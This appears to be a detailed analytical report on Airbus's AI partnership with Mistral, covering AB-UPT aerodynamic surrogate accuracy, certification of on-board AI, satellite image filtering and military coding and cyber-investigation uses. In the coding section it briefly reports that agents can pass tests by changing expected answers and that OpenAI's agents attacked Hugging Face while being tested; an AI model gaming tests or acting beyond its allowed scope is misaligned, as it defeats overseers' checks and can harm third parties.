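AB-UPT was trained on 400 detailed simulations of cars, each with a reported computing cost of roughly $2,000, and tested on 50 more. Its errors were 3.8% for surface pressure, 5.9% for air velocity and 35% for vorticity. It beat eight other models on all three measures, including Transolver, a popular rival, whose errors were 4.8%, 6.8% and 38%. But with an error of 35%, it still predicted the swirling air behind a car poorly.

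Those results also relied on points from the solver's mesh, which an engineer with a new design would not yet have. When the team took the surface points from the CAD file and spread the air points evenly, the error rose only slightly for pressure, to 4.1%, but more than doubled for vorticity, to 76.5%. AB-UPT does work without remeshing, as Mistral advertises, but its vorticity predictions are then much less accurate.

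### Tests on an airliner shape

Aircraft are harder to simulate in one respect, because shock waves form on their wings near the speed of sound. A shock wave is a very thin layer where the air pressure jumps.

*AB-UPT for Automotive and Aerospace Applications* (Alkin, Kurle and colleagues, 2025) used 1,698 simulations based on NASA's Common Research Model, a public airliner design. The simulations included the fuselage and wings but no engines or tail, and varied features such as the wings' sweep, twist and proportions. There were 1,138 simulations at Mach 0.5, half the speed of sound, and 560 at Mach 0.85, a typical cruising speed for a long-haul airliner. The team trained a separate model for each speed and held back a tenth of the simulations for testing.

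To get lift and drag, they added up the predicted pressure and friction over the whole surface. The worst error in either force was at most 2%. Whether that is good enough depends on the decision. Engineers usually compare drag using the drag coefficient:

C<sub>D</sub> = 2D ÷ (ρv²A)

Here D is the drag force, ρ the density of the air, v the speed and A a reference area, usually that of the wing. One "drag count" is a difference of 0.0001 in the drag coefficient. For an airliner with a coefficient of 0.03, or 300 counts, an error of 2% is six counts. A model with that error would be accurate enough to rule out bad wings, but not to choose between two good ones that differ by one count.

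The average error in surface pressure was more than three times as high at Mach 0.85 as at Mach 0.5. Shocks are probably the main reason, though the model for Mach 0.85 also had only half as many training examples. Its error was 0.08% of the average pressure, but this makes the error look small because the percentage appears to be a share of the total air pressure, most of which would be there even if the aircraft were standing still. Friction has no such background level, and its error was 13%. The errors in the forces were smaller than that, partly because errors at different points tend to cancel when added up.

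The solver in this study had refined its mesh automatically around features such as shocks, so the positions of the points gave clues about where the shocks were. When the researchers gave the trained model an evenly spaced mesh of the same aircraft, its force predictions became much worse. Training the model on evenly spaced points from the start fixed the problem. It could then predict lift and drag from a CAD shape in 0.6 seconds, while the full set of predictions on the solver's mesh took about 25 seconds. Designers don't have a refined mesh before the first solver run, so anyone testing a surrogate at Airbus should give it only the information available at that point.

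### Thirty thousand wings

Paischer, Cotteleer and colleagues (2025) simulated 29,727 wings with a RANS solver for Emmi AI's largest aerospace test, reported in *Going with the Speed of Sound*. They varied each wing's span, taper, sweep and root chord (its front-to-back depth where it would join the fuselage), as well as the air speed and the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air). *FSAN* (2026), which presents a different model trained on the same wings, lists speeds from Mach 0.43 to 0.87 and angles of attack from −10° to 10°. About half the cases were therefore below Mach 0.65, where shocks are much less of a problem.

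The researchers trained AB-UPT on 25,727 cases and tested it on three sets of 1,000. They chose one set at random. Another came from the middle of the range of designs and conditions, and the last from its outer edge. The relative L2 errors were:

| Test wings | Surface pressure | Friction | Air velocity | Vorticity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle of the range | 0.2% | 2.1% | 1.0% | 7.1% |
| Random | 0.5% | 4.1% | 3.3% | 10.2% |
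| Outer edge | 0.8% | 5.5% | 4.9% | 12.6% |

For lift and drag they reported R², the share of the variation in the solver's values that the predictions account for. At the outer edge it was 1.0 for lift and 0.998 for drag. These scores are excellent, but R² can be high despite sizeable errors when the test cases vary widely. If drag varied across the wings with a standard deviation of 300 counts, an R² of 0.998 would mean a typical error of about 13 counts.

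The harder test used 248 more simulations of a new wing, at angles of attack from −30° to 30° and sweep angles up to 70°, whereas the training wings had no more than 40° of sweep. R² fell to 0.911 for lift and 0.804 for drag. AB-UPT still predicted the best trade-off between lift and drag well at 50° of sweep, but it did worse beyond that. Accuracy fell gradually outside the training range, which is more useful for Airbus to know than the errors at 70°, since no airliner has wings swept back that far.

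However, all 30,000 wings have the same cross-section, a simple symmetrical shape known as NACA 0012, and *OptiWing3D* (2025) lists them as having no local shape variation. Designers of airliner wings vary the cross-section along the span, partly to weaken the shocks, so the study did not test AB-UPT on one of the changes they care about most.

Paischer and colleagues also used AB-UPT to clean the data. They inspected simulations that it predicted unusually badly and removed those with bad meshes or failed solver runs. But a faulty simulation that AB-UPT happened to predict well would have stayed in, so the cleaning could have slightly inflated the scores.

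### Outside comparisons

Emmi AI's own researchers ran all the tests described so far. The most useful outside check is on cars. In *CarBench*, Elrefaie, Shu and colleagues (2025) compared eleven models on 1,154 cars that were not in the training data. A version of AB-UPT supplied by its developers came first, with a surface-pressure error of 13.6%. When Elrefaie and colleagues trained AB-UPT themselves, using only the benchmark's training cars, the error was 15.4%, higher than for two versions of Transolver (14.6% and 15.0%). The developers may have tuned their version better or given it additional data.

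On the 30,000 wings, too, AB-UPT and Transolver had the same errors for surface pressure and friction, to the precision reported. AB-UPT was clearly better only for the surrounding air. Since lift and drag depend only on surface pressure and friction, Airbus might do just as well with Transolver for many jobs. *Evaluation of State-of-the-Art Deep Learning Architectures for Aerodynamical Predictions* (Scherz, Hines and Bekemeyer, 2026) tested four models on airfoils and an industrial-scale aircraft, and singled out Transolver and a design that passes information along the mesh as promising.

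As with language models, Mistral's main advantage over a free model may therefore be its people.

Newer wing datasets are more realistic. *SuperWing* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2025) contains 28,856 simulated solutions for 4,239 wings whose cross-section, twist and upward slope change along the span. Two transformer models trained on them had an error of 2.5 drag counts on unseen cases. Models trained on these wings also transferred well to two standard airliner test shapes, one of them NASA's. This is encouraging for Airbus because it suggests that training on varied wings can prepare a model for a real one.

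Results for racing cars are less encouraging. Cenzato and colleagues, several of them from BMW, which is also a Mistral customer, ran 770 simulations of a front wing close to the ground to test six surrogates, including AB-UPT. They wrote that current surrogates cannot give satisfactory results in high-performance motorsport because the airflow is complex and changes between designs are large.

### When a surrogate saves time

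Suppose each solver run takes 10 hours, and a team runs 500 designs to train a surrogate and 50 more to check it. Those runs take 5,500 solver hours. Simulating 10,000 variants directly would take 100,000 hours, so the surrogate saves almost 95% of the solver time. Predicting all 10,000 variants with the surrogate, at 25 seconds each, adds only about 70 hours on one GPU.

The surrogate saves solver time only beyond about 550 variants. A team comparing 200 wing tips would need 2,000 hours to simulate them all, 3,500 fewer than if it built a surrogate first.

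Several things can move that threshold:

- Running the solver on the surrogate's 20 best designs adds 200 hours and raises it to 570 variants.
- If the checks go badly and the team needs another 500 training runs, it rises to 1,050.
- If the team can reuse 300 old simulations for training, it falls to 250.

Airbus must have many old simulations. They are useful for training only if Airbus can still match each result to the geometry and solver settings that produced it. Its DDMS programme is meant to preserve this kind of link.

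The comparison with 10,000 direct runs also overstates the surrogate's advantage a little, because nobody would do that many. Good optimisation software uses each run to work out how to improve the shape and may need only a few hundred. So a surrogate may not make a design project much cheaper, but it lets the team consider many more designs. It is a better investment if several projects can share it, and Mistral says one model should serve "an entire design family".

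### How a surrogate can mislead a designer

A surrogate can misplace a shock and still have a small average error. Suppose it predicts pressure at 1,000 points along a strip of wing and puts the shock too far back by 1% of the strip's length. Ten points might then be wrong by 10,000 pascals each, but the average error over the strip would be only 100 pascals. The mistake could still be important, because the shock's position affects how the air twists the wing and when buffeting begins to shake the aircraft.

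Paischer and colleagues note that neural networks tend to learn smooth patterns. This helped in their study, because AB-UPT left out false streaks of friction that the solver had produced. But the same tendency may also remove real details.

Engineers can catch such errors by plotting the predicted pressure along several slices of the wing and looking at the worst cases. Alkin and colleagues did this at Mach 0.85, and in their worst case the prediction was good on only two of three slices. The French aerospace laboratory ONERA ran a contest to predict conditions on an aircraft's surface and scored it partly on the worst error. The winners report in *Neural Field Ensembles for Aerodynamic Surface Prediction* (2026) that their biggest gains came from working specifically on that error.

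Unfamiliar geometry is harder to guard against, because the surrogate will produce a plausible-looking result for almost any shape. A model trained on wings without engines might predict a smooth flow exactly where an engine would disturb it. Randomly chosen test cases won't reveal this error, because they resemble the training cases. It is better to test on a whole family of shapes left out of training, as Cenzato and colleagues did with 15 wing profiles. A team can also train several surrogates and distrust designs on which they disagree. Agreement is less informative, because models trained on the same data can make the same mistake.

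An optimiser makes these errors worse by searching for the lowest predicted drag. Suppose 10,000 wings all have a true drag of 300 counts, and the surrogate's errors are random, with a standard deviation of 2.5 counts. The lowest prediction will then typically be about 290 counts, a saving of ten counts that doesn't exist. A real optimiser can produce an even larger false saving, because it can keep changing a shape in the direction where the surrogate most underestimates drag.

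The remedy is to run the solver on the best designs the surrogate finds, add the results to the training data and search again. *Surrogate-Newton coupling enables fast and reliable steady CFD for out-of-distribution geometries* (Lei, Tang and colleagues, 2026) goes further by using the surrogate's prediction as the solver's starting guess. The solver then corrects the guess until the equations balance. In 200 timed cases, the solver ran 5.8 times faster from this guess than from a uniform flow. A complete wing optimisation, in which the surrogate narrowed the choice to four candidates at a time, ran 17.3 times faster than with the solver alone.

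That is a much smaller gain than going from hours to seconds, but the final result still comes from a solver. Zafar also recommends using surrogates this way. This looks like the best way for Airbus to start, because a bad prediction would mostly waste time and would be much less likely to lead to a bad wing.

### Why certification still needs solvers and tests

Mistral itself reserves traditional solvers for "verification and edge cases", and certification is a clear example of verification.

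For decades, engineers have compared the results of established solvers with wind-tunnel and flight measurements. They can also refine the mesh and see whether the result changes. A surrogate's test score applies only to shapes like those in its test set, and a new aircraft may not resemble them. Airbus would have to run the solver on a new wing to show that the surrogate was right about it, and could then submit the solver's result instead.

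A surrogate also can't be more reliable than its training data. If the solver's turbulence model predicts that air will separate from the wing too late near a stall, the surrogate will learn the same error. It can still match the solver perfectly, so only a physical test can reveal the problem. For structures, European and American rules let a manufacturer rely on analysis alone only if experience has shown the method to be reliable for that type of structure. Otherwise, the manufacturer must test the real structure under load.

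Valentin told JDN that certification authorities demand complete transparency about algorithms. He added that engineers can validate what AI generates with deterministic tests, which always give the same result for the same input. He was answering a question about systems on board aircraft, but the approach suits design even better. Engineers can use a surrogate to generate a wing design without having to trust the surrogate, because they can check the design with the solver and in a wind tunnel.

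Surrogates could still save time during certification by helping engineers choose which cases to check. An airliner's structure has to withstand thousands of combinations of speed, weight and manoeuvre, and a surrogate could pick out the most severe for the solver to run. It might discard the worst one, so Airbus could test for this by running the solver on a random sample of the discarded cases.

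The most convincing evidence for outsiders would be a test on a real aircraft. Airbus could train a surrogate model without any data from the A350, use it to predict the A350's drag at several speeds, and publish how far the predictions differ from flight measurements.

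## AI on board aircraft and spacecraft

On-board AI is the least advanced part of the agreement, mainly because a crew about to land has only seconds to judge a warning, while an engineer can spend a week checking a surrogate model's output for a wing. Airbus is only exploring on-board AI and gives one example, automatic object recognition. Pooja Narayan also mentioned pilot assistance to Dubois, and Arthur Mensch has spoken of AI in the cockpit. Neither company has announced a product or a date.

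Fabrice Valentin, Airbus's AI strategy chief, was more cautious. He told JDN that automated flight remains long-term research, although people immediately imagine automated aircraft when they hear "AI" and "Airbus" together. This is consistent with what Narayan said, because an assistant that finds the right checklist does not fly the aircraft.

### Vision-based landing and DragonFly

Airbus began testing cameras as a landing aid well before Mistral existed. Airliners that land automatically usually follow radio beams from an instrument landing system beside the runway, but many smaller airports don't have one. In June 2018 Airbus launched the ATTOL (Autonomous Taxi, Take-Off and Landing) project to show that image recognition could replace such equipment. By mid-2020 an A350 test aircraft had taxied, taken off and landed automatically with the help of cameras.

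In a typical system of this kind, a neural network finds the edges of the runway in the image. The system then uses geometry to calculate the aircraft's position from the runway's known size. If the camera has 4,000 pixels across a 60° field of view, a runway 45 m wide is about 57 pixels wide in the image from 3 km away, and a one-pixel error changes the estimated distance by about 50 m. From 500 m away, the runway is about 340 pixels wide and the same error changes the estimate by 1.5 m. The estimate becomes more accurate as the aircraft approaches, provided the network has found the edges of the runway and not those of a taxiway beside it.

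Airbus's innovation subsidiary, Airbus UpNext, launched DragonFly in November 2020 to look for practical uses. Airbus (2023) announced that it was testing automatic emergency diversion during cruise, automatic landing and taxi assistance on an A350-1000 test aircraft. According to Aerospace Testing International, the system handled a simulated incapacitation of a crew member in flight. AVweb's *Airbus Tests Pilot Assistance Technologies* reported that in early tests the system had also generated new flight paths and given crews taxi guidance with obstacle alerts.

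The trials showed that these functions could work on a real airliner. Airbus has not published how often the system missed an obstacle or raised a false alarm, so outsiders can't tell how close it came to being a usable product. DragonFly was due to finish at the end of March 2023, a month before Mistral's founding, so any work Mistral does on object recognition will build on Airbus's experience.

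Valentin said that DragonFly had several offshoots, mostly in visual landing, and had shown the need to test AI and the quality of the data it collects in real conditions. A parallel project, Auto'Mate, applied similar technology to air-to-air refuelling, using cameras, precise satellite positioning and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses.

Optimate, which Airbus UpNext launched in 2023, combines these technologies. It began with an A350 cockpit on wheels and is meant to end with a test A350 completing an automated journey from gate to gate. The project includes collision protection and a virtual assistant that interprets instructions from air traffic control. Euronews' *Airbus at Vivatech* (2026) describes tests of radar, lidar, cameras and AI for detecting obstacles.

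Airbus (2026) called the gate-to-gate flight the last research step before decisions on industrialisation and certification, but in the same article it described its camera-based landing system as "far from commercial certification". Even if Airbus decides to develop the technology further, approval could still take many years.

### One failure in a billion flight hours

Valentin told JDN that Airbus traditionally works to a requirement of 10⁻⁹, which he described as a search for absolute certainty. The requirement does allow a very small risk, since a failure that could destroy an airliner may have an average probability of up to about one in a billion per flight hour.

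European certification guidance derives this figure from past accidents. Serious accidents used to happen about once per million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. The guidance then assumes that an airliner has about 100 possible catastrophic failures and gives each an equal share of the risk:

10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

To show that hardware fails rarely enough, manufacturers combine failure rates they can measure rather than flying for billions of hours. If each of two independent computers fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Software doesn't wear out, so its developers instead show that they followed a strict process. They trace each requirement to the code that meets it and test that code.

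Neural networks fit neither method well. Nobody writes the weights by hand, so an engineer can't trace the requirement "detect a vehicle on the runway" to particular weights. The standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE identified this as a gap in current certification methods (*ARP6983 / ED-324*, 2025). Adding a second computer with the same network doesn't help much, because both will make the same mistake when they receive the same image.

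Testing alone would take far too long. If a system fails at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing no failure in T hours is e<sup>−λT</sup>. To be 95% confident that the rate is below λ, engineers need enough failure-free hours to bring that chance down to 5%:

T = ln 20 ÷ λ ≈ 3 ÷ λ

For a rate of one in a billion, T is about 3 billion hours. A fleet of 1,000 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would take 1,000 years to fly that long. Even the fleet of about 12,000 aircraft connected to Skywise would take more than 80 years. A single failure would raise the requirement to about 4.7 billion hours. Engineers would also have to start again after retraining the model.

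The targets are lower for less serious failures:

| Worst effect of a failure | Highest acceptable rate per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time for 1,000 aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic: could destroy the aircraft | 1 in 1 billion | 3 billion | 1,000 years |
| Hazardous: large loss of safety margin | 1 in 10 million | 30 million | 10 years |
| Major: significant loss of safety margin | 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 5 weeks |
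| Minor: slight loss of safety margin | 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 9 hours |

A good vision model might still fall far short of the standard in the top row. If it makes one dangerous mistake in 10,000 landings and flights average two hours, it makes one in 20,000 flight hours, which is 50,000 times the catastrophic limit. The short times in the bottom rows are misleading, because 1,000 aircraft flying for five weeks in summer will not encounter any snow.

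### Ways to ask less of the model

In a 2021 draft, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) acknowledged that engineers might not always be able to open the AI "black box" far enough, and might have to deal with its "inherent uncertainty" in other ways. To compare the main options, suppose a camera system warns a landing crew about a vehicle on the runway.

The simplest option is to make the system advisory. If pilots and controllers keep watching the runway as they do now, they are no worse off when the system misses a vehicle than they would be without it. A false alarm usually causes a go-around, in which the crew abandons the landing and tries again. Engineers might then be able to classify the system's failures as major or minor, which would make testing feasible. But pilots, like document reviewers, may look less carefully once they trust the software, which would make a miss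 more dangerous than the safety assessment assumed. EASA (2026) warned other aviation authorities in September that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough by itself.

A conventional monitor is a simpler program, certified to a higher standard, that can override the model. It suits automatic landing well because it can disconnect the camera system and prompt the crew to go around if the camera and satellite navigation give positions that differ too much. For the obstacle alert, a monitor could reject an alarm if the supposed vehicle is outside the runway or if radar detects nothing there, but it could also reject a real alarm. It would help much less with vehicles the model misses, because no simple rule can establish that an empty-looking runway is empty.

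Airbus could instead restrict the alert to daylight, good visibility and runways where engineers have tested it. This makes the testing manageable, but crews would benefit most from the alert at night and in mist. The system also has to detect when conditions fall outside its limits, which is easy for the time of day, but it may miss other problems such as a dirty lens.

Valentin's suggestion of checking AI output with deterministic tests works best when a good answer is hard to find but easy to check. In an emergency diversion, for example, a model could propose an airport and a route, and ordinary software could check the fuel, terrain and runway length. The obstacle alert doesn't benefit in the same way, since checking its answer means looking for the vehicle again. EASA applies a similar principle to tools that aviation companies use on the ground, which may not need qualification if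 somebody fully and independently verifies their output. This helps Airbus's document work more than its object recognition.

An obstacle alert would therefore probably be advisory, with a second sensor to confirm alarms and limits on when crews may use it.

### False alarms and missed obstacles

Suppose a vehicle is on the runway in one landing out of a million, and the system detects 99% of such vehicles. If it raises a false alarm once in 10,000 landings, a million landings will produce about 100 false alarms and one correct one, so about 99% of the alarms will be false.

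If the system raised a false alarm once in 10,000 landings, a pilot who makes 300 landings a year would get one about every 33 years, and would probably take it seriously. An airline with 1,000 landings a day would have one unnecessary go-around every ten days. If the rate were once in 100 landings, the same pilot would get three false alarms a year and would soon learn to ignore them.

The lower rate is difficult to achieve. A system that examines ten images a second for the last minute of the approach processes 600 images per landing. If errors in different images were independent, it could make no more than one false detection in 6 million images. Engineers can relax this limit by having the system raise the alarm only after detections in five images in a row. That removes brief errors but not a reflection on wet tarmac that looks like a car in all five images. It also delays the alarm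 by about half a second, during which an airliner travels about 35 m.

False alarms during take-off are more dangerous, because if the crew brakes at high speed, the aircraft may run off the end of the runway. Airliners already suppress many warnings in this phase, and would probably need to suppress obstacle alerts too.

A vehicle goes unnoticed only if the pilots and the camera system both miss it. Pilots mostly miss vehicles in mist, darkness or glare, which also affect cameras. Suppose pilots fail to notice 5% of vehicles in time. If the camera system detects 99% of these, only 0.05% of all vehicles go unnoticed. If it detects only 60%, 2% go unnoticed, which is 40 times as many. Radar works much better than a camera in mist, so Optimate's combination of sensors makes sense.

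Airbus could measure false alarms by running the system on airliners in service without showing its alerts to the crews. With 100 aircraft each making four landings a day, it would record about 146,000 landings in a year and, at the lower rate, about 15 false alarms. Those flights would probably include no vehicles on the runway, so Airbus would have to stage or simulate such cases to measure misses, and the result would depend on how realistic they were.

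### Which kinds of AI the rules cover

Europe does not yet have finished rules for certifying AI on aircraft. EASA's plan is its AI Roadmap 2.0, published in May 2023, which distinguishes four levels:

- Level 0 gathers and analyses information automatically, without a direct link to decisions.
- Level 1 assists people, for example with a decision.
- Level 2 takes decisions or actions automatically, under human oversight.
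- Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention at the time.

An obstacle alert would belong to Level 1. Landing an aircraft whose crew was unconscious would probably belong to Level 3.

In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on AI, NPA 2025-07. EASA says they set general standards for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2 and both supervised and unsupervised machine learning. A supervised model learns from examples labelled with the right answer, such as images in which people have marked the runway, while an unsupervised model finds patterns in unlabelled data. EASA left other kinds for later, including generative AI, which includes language models, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*.

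Public comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not yet published its responses in September, according to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026). A second proposal would apply the general standards to particular fields of aviation.

In June 2026, EASA also published draft guidance, Proposed Issue 03 of its AI concept paper. According to EASA (2026), the draft adds symbolic AI (which works with explicit rules and facts), reinforcement learning (in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards) and Level 3.

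The joint standard from EUROCAE and SAE International, known as ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States, will set out how manufacturers should develop these systems and produce the evidence. Its first issue is narrower than EASA's proposal. According to the 2025 draft, it covers only supervised learning that finishes before the system enters service, so a model can't keep learning in flight. It also excludes functions above development assurance level C, which corresponds to major failures, so it wouldn't cover a model whose failure could cause a crash.

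| Document | Status | Kinds of AI covered |
|---|---|---|
| NPA 2025-07 | EASA considering comments (September 2026) | Supervised and unsupervised learning, at Levels 1 and 2 |
| Concept paper, Proposed Issue 03 | Comments closed in August 2026 | Adds reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and Level 3 |
| ED-324/ARP6983, first issue | Draft, due on 31 December 2026 | Supervised learning, fixed before use, up to level C |

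SAE and EUROCAE had hoped to publish the standard in June 2026, after dealing with about 1,800 comments from an SAE ballot. EUROCAE's WG-114 is now targeting the end of the year for the standard and mid-2027 for a report on how to deal with reinforcement learning. Sandrine Serres of Airbus co-chairs WG-114, which gives the company some influence over the standard. According to EASA, Airbus Protect, another part of the Airbus group, took part in a two-year research project on approving machine learning.

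Airbus does not have to wait for all these documents. When existing rules do not cover a new feature, EASA can set special conditions for that project, and it was already using its first two concept papers this way when it published the roadmap. Planning takes longer this way, because the manufacturer has to agree the requirements with EASA case by case. The United States has not settled how to certify such systems either. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems* (2026), a report on research that ran from 2021 to 2024, describes uncertainty about how to do so with confidence.

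The rules favour AI trained on labelled data, which is the kind Airbus needs least help with. A network that recognises runways, for example, usually learns from labelled images, so it fits both EASA's proposal and the joint standard. Language models, Mistral's speciality, learn mostly by predicting text, and developers usually train them further with reinforcement learning, so the standard's first issue doesn't cover them. Mistral could still help Airbus to train a small vision model, but many other companies can do that too.

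### Assistance to pilots

A pilot assistant is a more natural use for a language model. It could find a procedure in the flight manual, summarise the weather at diversion airports, or transcribe air traffic control instructions for the crew to compare with what they heard.

An onboard assistant should not calculate safety-critical numbers itself. If a pilot asks how much runway the aircraft needs in wet conditions, the assistant should pass the weight, wind and runway condition to an approved calculator and show the result. Valentin mentioned this approach when he said that AI agents can use deterministic tools. The assistant could still enter "dry" by mistake and get the distance for a dry runway, so the display should show the inputs as well.

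Other developers are ahead of Airbus and Mistral in showing such assistants in public. EASA chose a cockpit system from Kairós Aeroespacial as one of ten finalists from 50 submissions for its first "AI Olympics" in September, Ryan reported. The system organises information, helps crews compare options and points out uncertainty. Kairós says the pilot still makes the decisions and can trace the system's reasoning.

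The German Aerospace Center (DLR) tested another assistant, AIR-DA, with 21 commercial pilots in a simulator in autumn 2025 to study its effects on their workload and situational awareness (DLR, 2025). A trial of this size can reveal a confusing display, but not a rare error. If an assistant misled none of 21 pilots, the share of all pilots it would mislead could still be as high as 13%, at 95% confidence.

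Airbus may find it easiest to start with the tablets pilots already use for charts and calculations, because authorities are generally less strict about tablet software than about equipment built into the aircraft. Airbus's new Skywise company sells flight-operations software, so it would be an obvious place to offer a Mistral assistant, though neither company has announced one.

### Power, memory, heat and radiation

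On-board computers have strict limits on power and processing. Airbus also wants its engineers to understand exactly how the hardware behaves and to have access to every line of the software. Data centre operators can replace their AI chips every few years, but an airliner may fly for 25 years or more, and a replacement computer needs new approval.

Most on-board computers have too little memory for large language models. Even Ministral 3, with 14 billion weights, would be slow, because the computer must read nearly all of them from memory for each fragment of text the model writes. If each weight takes one byte and the computer can read 200 GB a second, the model can write at most about 14 fragments a second. That is fast enough for a short answer to a pilot, but too slow to describe ten images a second in a sentence each. A vision network with 10 million weights needs only about 10 MB to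 store them and can process video on a small chip.

Airbus wants "time-deterministic" computer vision, meaning that the result always arrives within a known time. This is easier to guarantee with a vision network, which does the same amount of calculation for every image, than with a language model, which takes longer to produce longer answers.

Nearly all the electricity a computer uses turns into heat. On an airliner, fans can blow air over the electronics, although thin air carries away less heat. A satellite has no air around it and has to radiate its heat into space. The amount a surface can radiate is:

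P = εσT⁴A

Here ε is the emissivity of the surface, σ is the Stefan–Boltzmann constant (5.67 × 10⁻⁸ W/m²K⁴), T is the temperature in kelvins and A is the area. At 300 K (27°C) and an emissivity of 0.9, one square metre radiates about 410 watts. A small 30-watt AI computer therefore needs a radiator slightly larger than a sheet of A4 paper. A 10-kilowatt server would need about 24 square metres, and more if the Sun or the Earth warmed the radiator.

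Radiation can change the model itself by flipping a bit in the computer's memory, and the effect depends on which bit flips. If a weight of 0.5 is stored in a common two-byte format, flipping the least significant bit changes it by about 0.0005, which will hardly matter. Flipping the top bit of the exponent changes it to 32,768, which could ruin every result.

Bit flips caused by cosmic radiation are a much bigger problem in space, but they also affect airliners, because more radiation reaches them at cruising altitude than on the ground. Engineers can use memory that corrects single flipped bits, reload the model's weights regularly from a protected copy, or run the calculation on three computers and take the majority result. Three computers use three times the power, so a small model has an advantage here too.

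### Satellites as a place to start

Satellites are harder on hardware than aircraft are, but AI errors on board pose less of a safety risk. An observation satellite carries no passengers and doesn't need an airworthiness certificate. If an onboard model misclassifies an image, the operator may lose that image. The ground team can then study the error and upload a corrected model.

The benefit is also easy to measure, because many satellites take more images than they can send to Earth. Suppose a satellite takes 1,000 images a day, of which 670 show mostly cloud, and can send 400. If it sends 400 at random, about 132 will be clear. If a model first discards 95% of the cloudy images and, by mistake, 2% of the clear ones, the satellite can send all 357 that remain. About 323 of those will be clear, roughly two and a half times as many. ESA's small Φ-sat-1 satellite, launched in 2020, carried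 a neural network for filtering out cloudy images.

Such a filter is a better first project for Airbus than an obstacle alert on an airliner. It is less suitable when a missing image matters a lot, for example if the satellite is looking for a ship in distress, or when an error could move the satellite. An operator can check the model by keeping a sample of the images it discards. A small vision network is enough for this job too, so Airbus would not need a language model from Mistral. Airbus has also chosen IBM as its partner for TerraShield, a project on analysing satellite images.

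Military aircraft may get on-board AI before airliners do, because national military authorities approve them and can accept different risks. Dassault Aviation announced in September 2026 that it had flown two AI algorithms on its Rafale fighter, one developed with Thales (Guillot, 2026, *Dassault Aviation a testé deux IA souveraines à bord du Rafale*). Dassault said the algorithms were mature enough for future versions of the aircraft but did not disclose what they do. Mistral had no announced role in the tests.

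Mistral's clearest recent step in space is a letter of intent with ESA, separate from the Airbus contract. Mensch and ESA's director general, Josef Aschbacher, signed it on 16 September 2026. It covers Earth observation, engineering, training and advanced AI for space. The main aims are to help engineers find knowledge, automate repetitive tasks and support people in making technical decisions. ESA mentioned running AI on European infrastructure, but not running Mistral's models on board satellites.

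## Military software, cyber investigation and command support

In May, Airbus named two defence uses for Mistral's technology: a coding assistant for military software and help with cyber investigation. In both, a specialist can check the output before anyone relies on it, so these uses are closer to drafting manuals than to running a model on board an aircraft. There may be others, because Airbus wrote of military needs "including" these two.

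Valentin seems to have had something more ambitious than a coding assistant in mind for military software. The web address of his June interview with JDN contains the French for "Mistral will develop a coding agent for military applications within our defence subsidiary", which was probably an earlier headline taken from his answers. A coding assistant suggests code to a programmer, while an agent can also edit files, run tests and try again. The future tense suggests that the agent did not exist yet.

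Both tools are to run on-premises. Quartz wrote that the cyber investigations would take place in "air-gapped" settings, a term Airbus did not use. On-premises computers can still connect to the internet, but networks that hold military secrets often don't, so Quartz may well be right. The examples below assume an isolated network.

### Writing code without the internet

Suppose a team needs a program for a ground station that reads radar messages and warns when two aircraft come within 5 nautical miles of each other. The work might go like this:

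1. Specification. An engineer writes down what the program must do, including the units and the longest message it should accept, say 512 bytes.
2. Draft. The model reads the specification and the existing code, then writes the program. It can use only the software libraries that the team has already checked and copied onto the network.
3. Tests. Software runs the program on sample messages and compares the results with the expected ones. An agent can fix its code and repeat this step.
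4. Review. A programmer reads the changes, and scanning software searches them for known kinds of security flaw.
5. Approval. An authorised person accepts that exact version, with a record of which requirement each part meets.

The finished program contains no neural network, so engineers can trace and test it like any other code. This avoids the main obstacle to certifying onboard AI.

The draft may still be insecure. If each message starts with a two-byte length field, the stated length can be as high as 65,535. A program that does not check this value could copy far more than 512 bytes into a 512-byte space and overwrite adjacent memory, which might let an attacker crash the station or take it over. Tests with normal messages would all pass. Fuzzing, which sends a program many random messages, would find the flaw almost at once because more than 99% of random lengths are too long. Fuzzing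 is much worse at finding a missing permission check, so the reviewer has to look for that.

Tests can also contain the same mistake as the code. Suppose the model reads a warning distance of 5 nautical miles as 5 km and writes both the program and its tests that way. The program passes a test that expects no warning at 6 km, even though 6 km is only 3.2 nautical miles and should trigger one. More tests from the same model may repeat the error. To catch it, someone who has not seen the code can write some tests from the specification or replay recorded flights for which the right answer is known.

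An agent can also pass tests without fixing anything if it can find or change the expected answers, and it may act outside the test. Boursorama's *Orange Cyberdefense annonce un partenariat avec Mistral sur la cybersécurité* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 while OpenAI was testing them, which raised new worries about agents' ability to break free of their instructions. Airbus should therefore keep its final tests on a computer the agent can't reach, even if the agent runs on an isolated network.

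Isolation has mixed effects on security. Language models sometimes invent the name of a library, and attackers can publish malicious code under that name, but an isolated computer can't download it. But the scanning software can detect only the flaws listed in its last update, which somebody has to carry in by hand.

Code review could become the bottleneck. If ten programmers each write 100 lines a day and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, the team needs five hours of review a day. If the agent triples the output, the team needs 15 hours. Lines written are therefore a poor measure of success, and Airbus could instead measure the time from specification to approval and the number of flaws found afterwards. It should expect many failed attempts on long jobs, given Large 4's score of 41% on Terminal-Bench 4.0.

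### Investigating a break-in

Cyber investigators work out how an intruder got in, what they did and whether they are still there. They start by gathering logs, the records that computers keep of events such as logins and file copies. The logs may run to 10 million lines. At 50 fragments of text per line, a model that can take in 250,000 fragments at once could read only 5,000 lines, or one in 2,000. Ordinary search software has to choose those lines first, and the model can't reason about the rest.

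The next job is to put the events in order, which is harder than it sounds because clocks differ. Here is an invented example from a summer night in Toulouse:

| Event | Time in the log | Clock | Corrected time (UTC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone logs in to an engineer's account from outside | 02:05 | Local time | 00:05 |
| Security software on a server stops | 00:09 | UTC | 00:09 |
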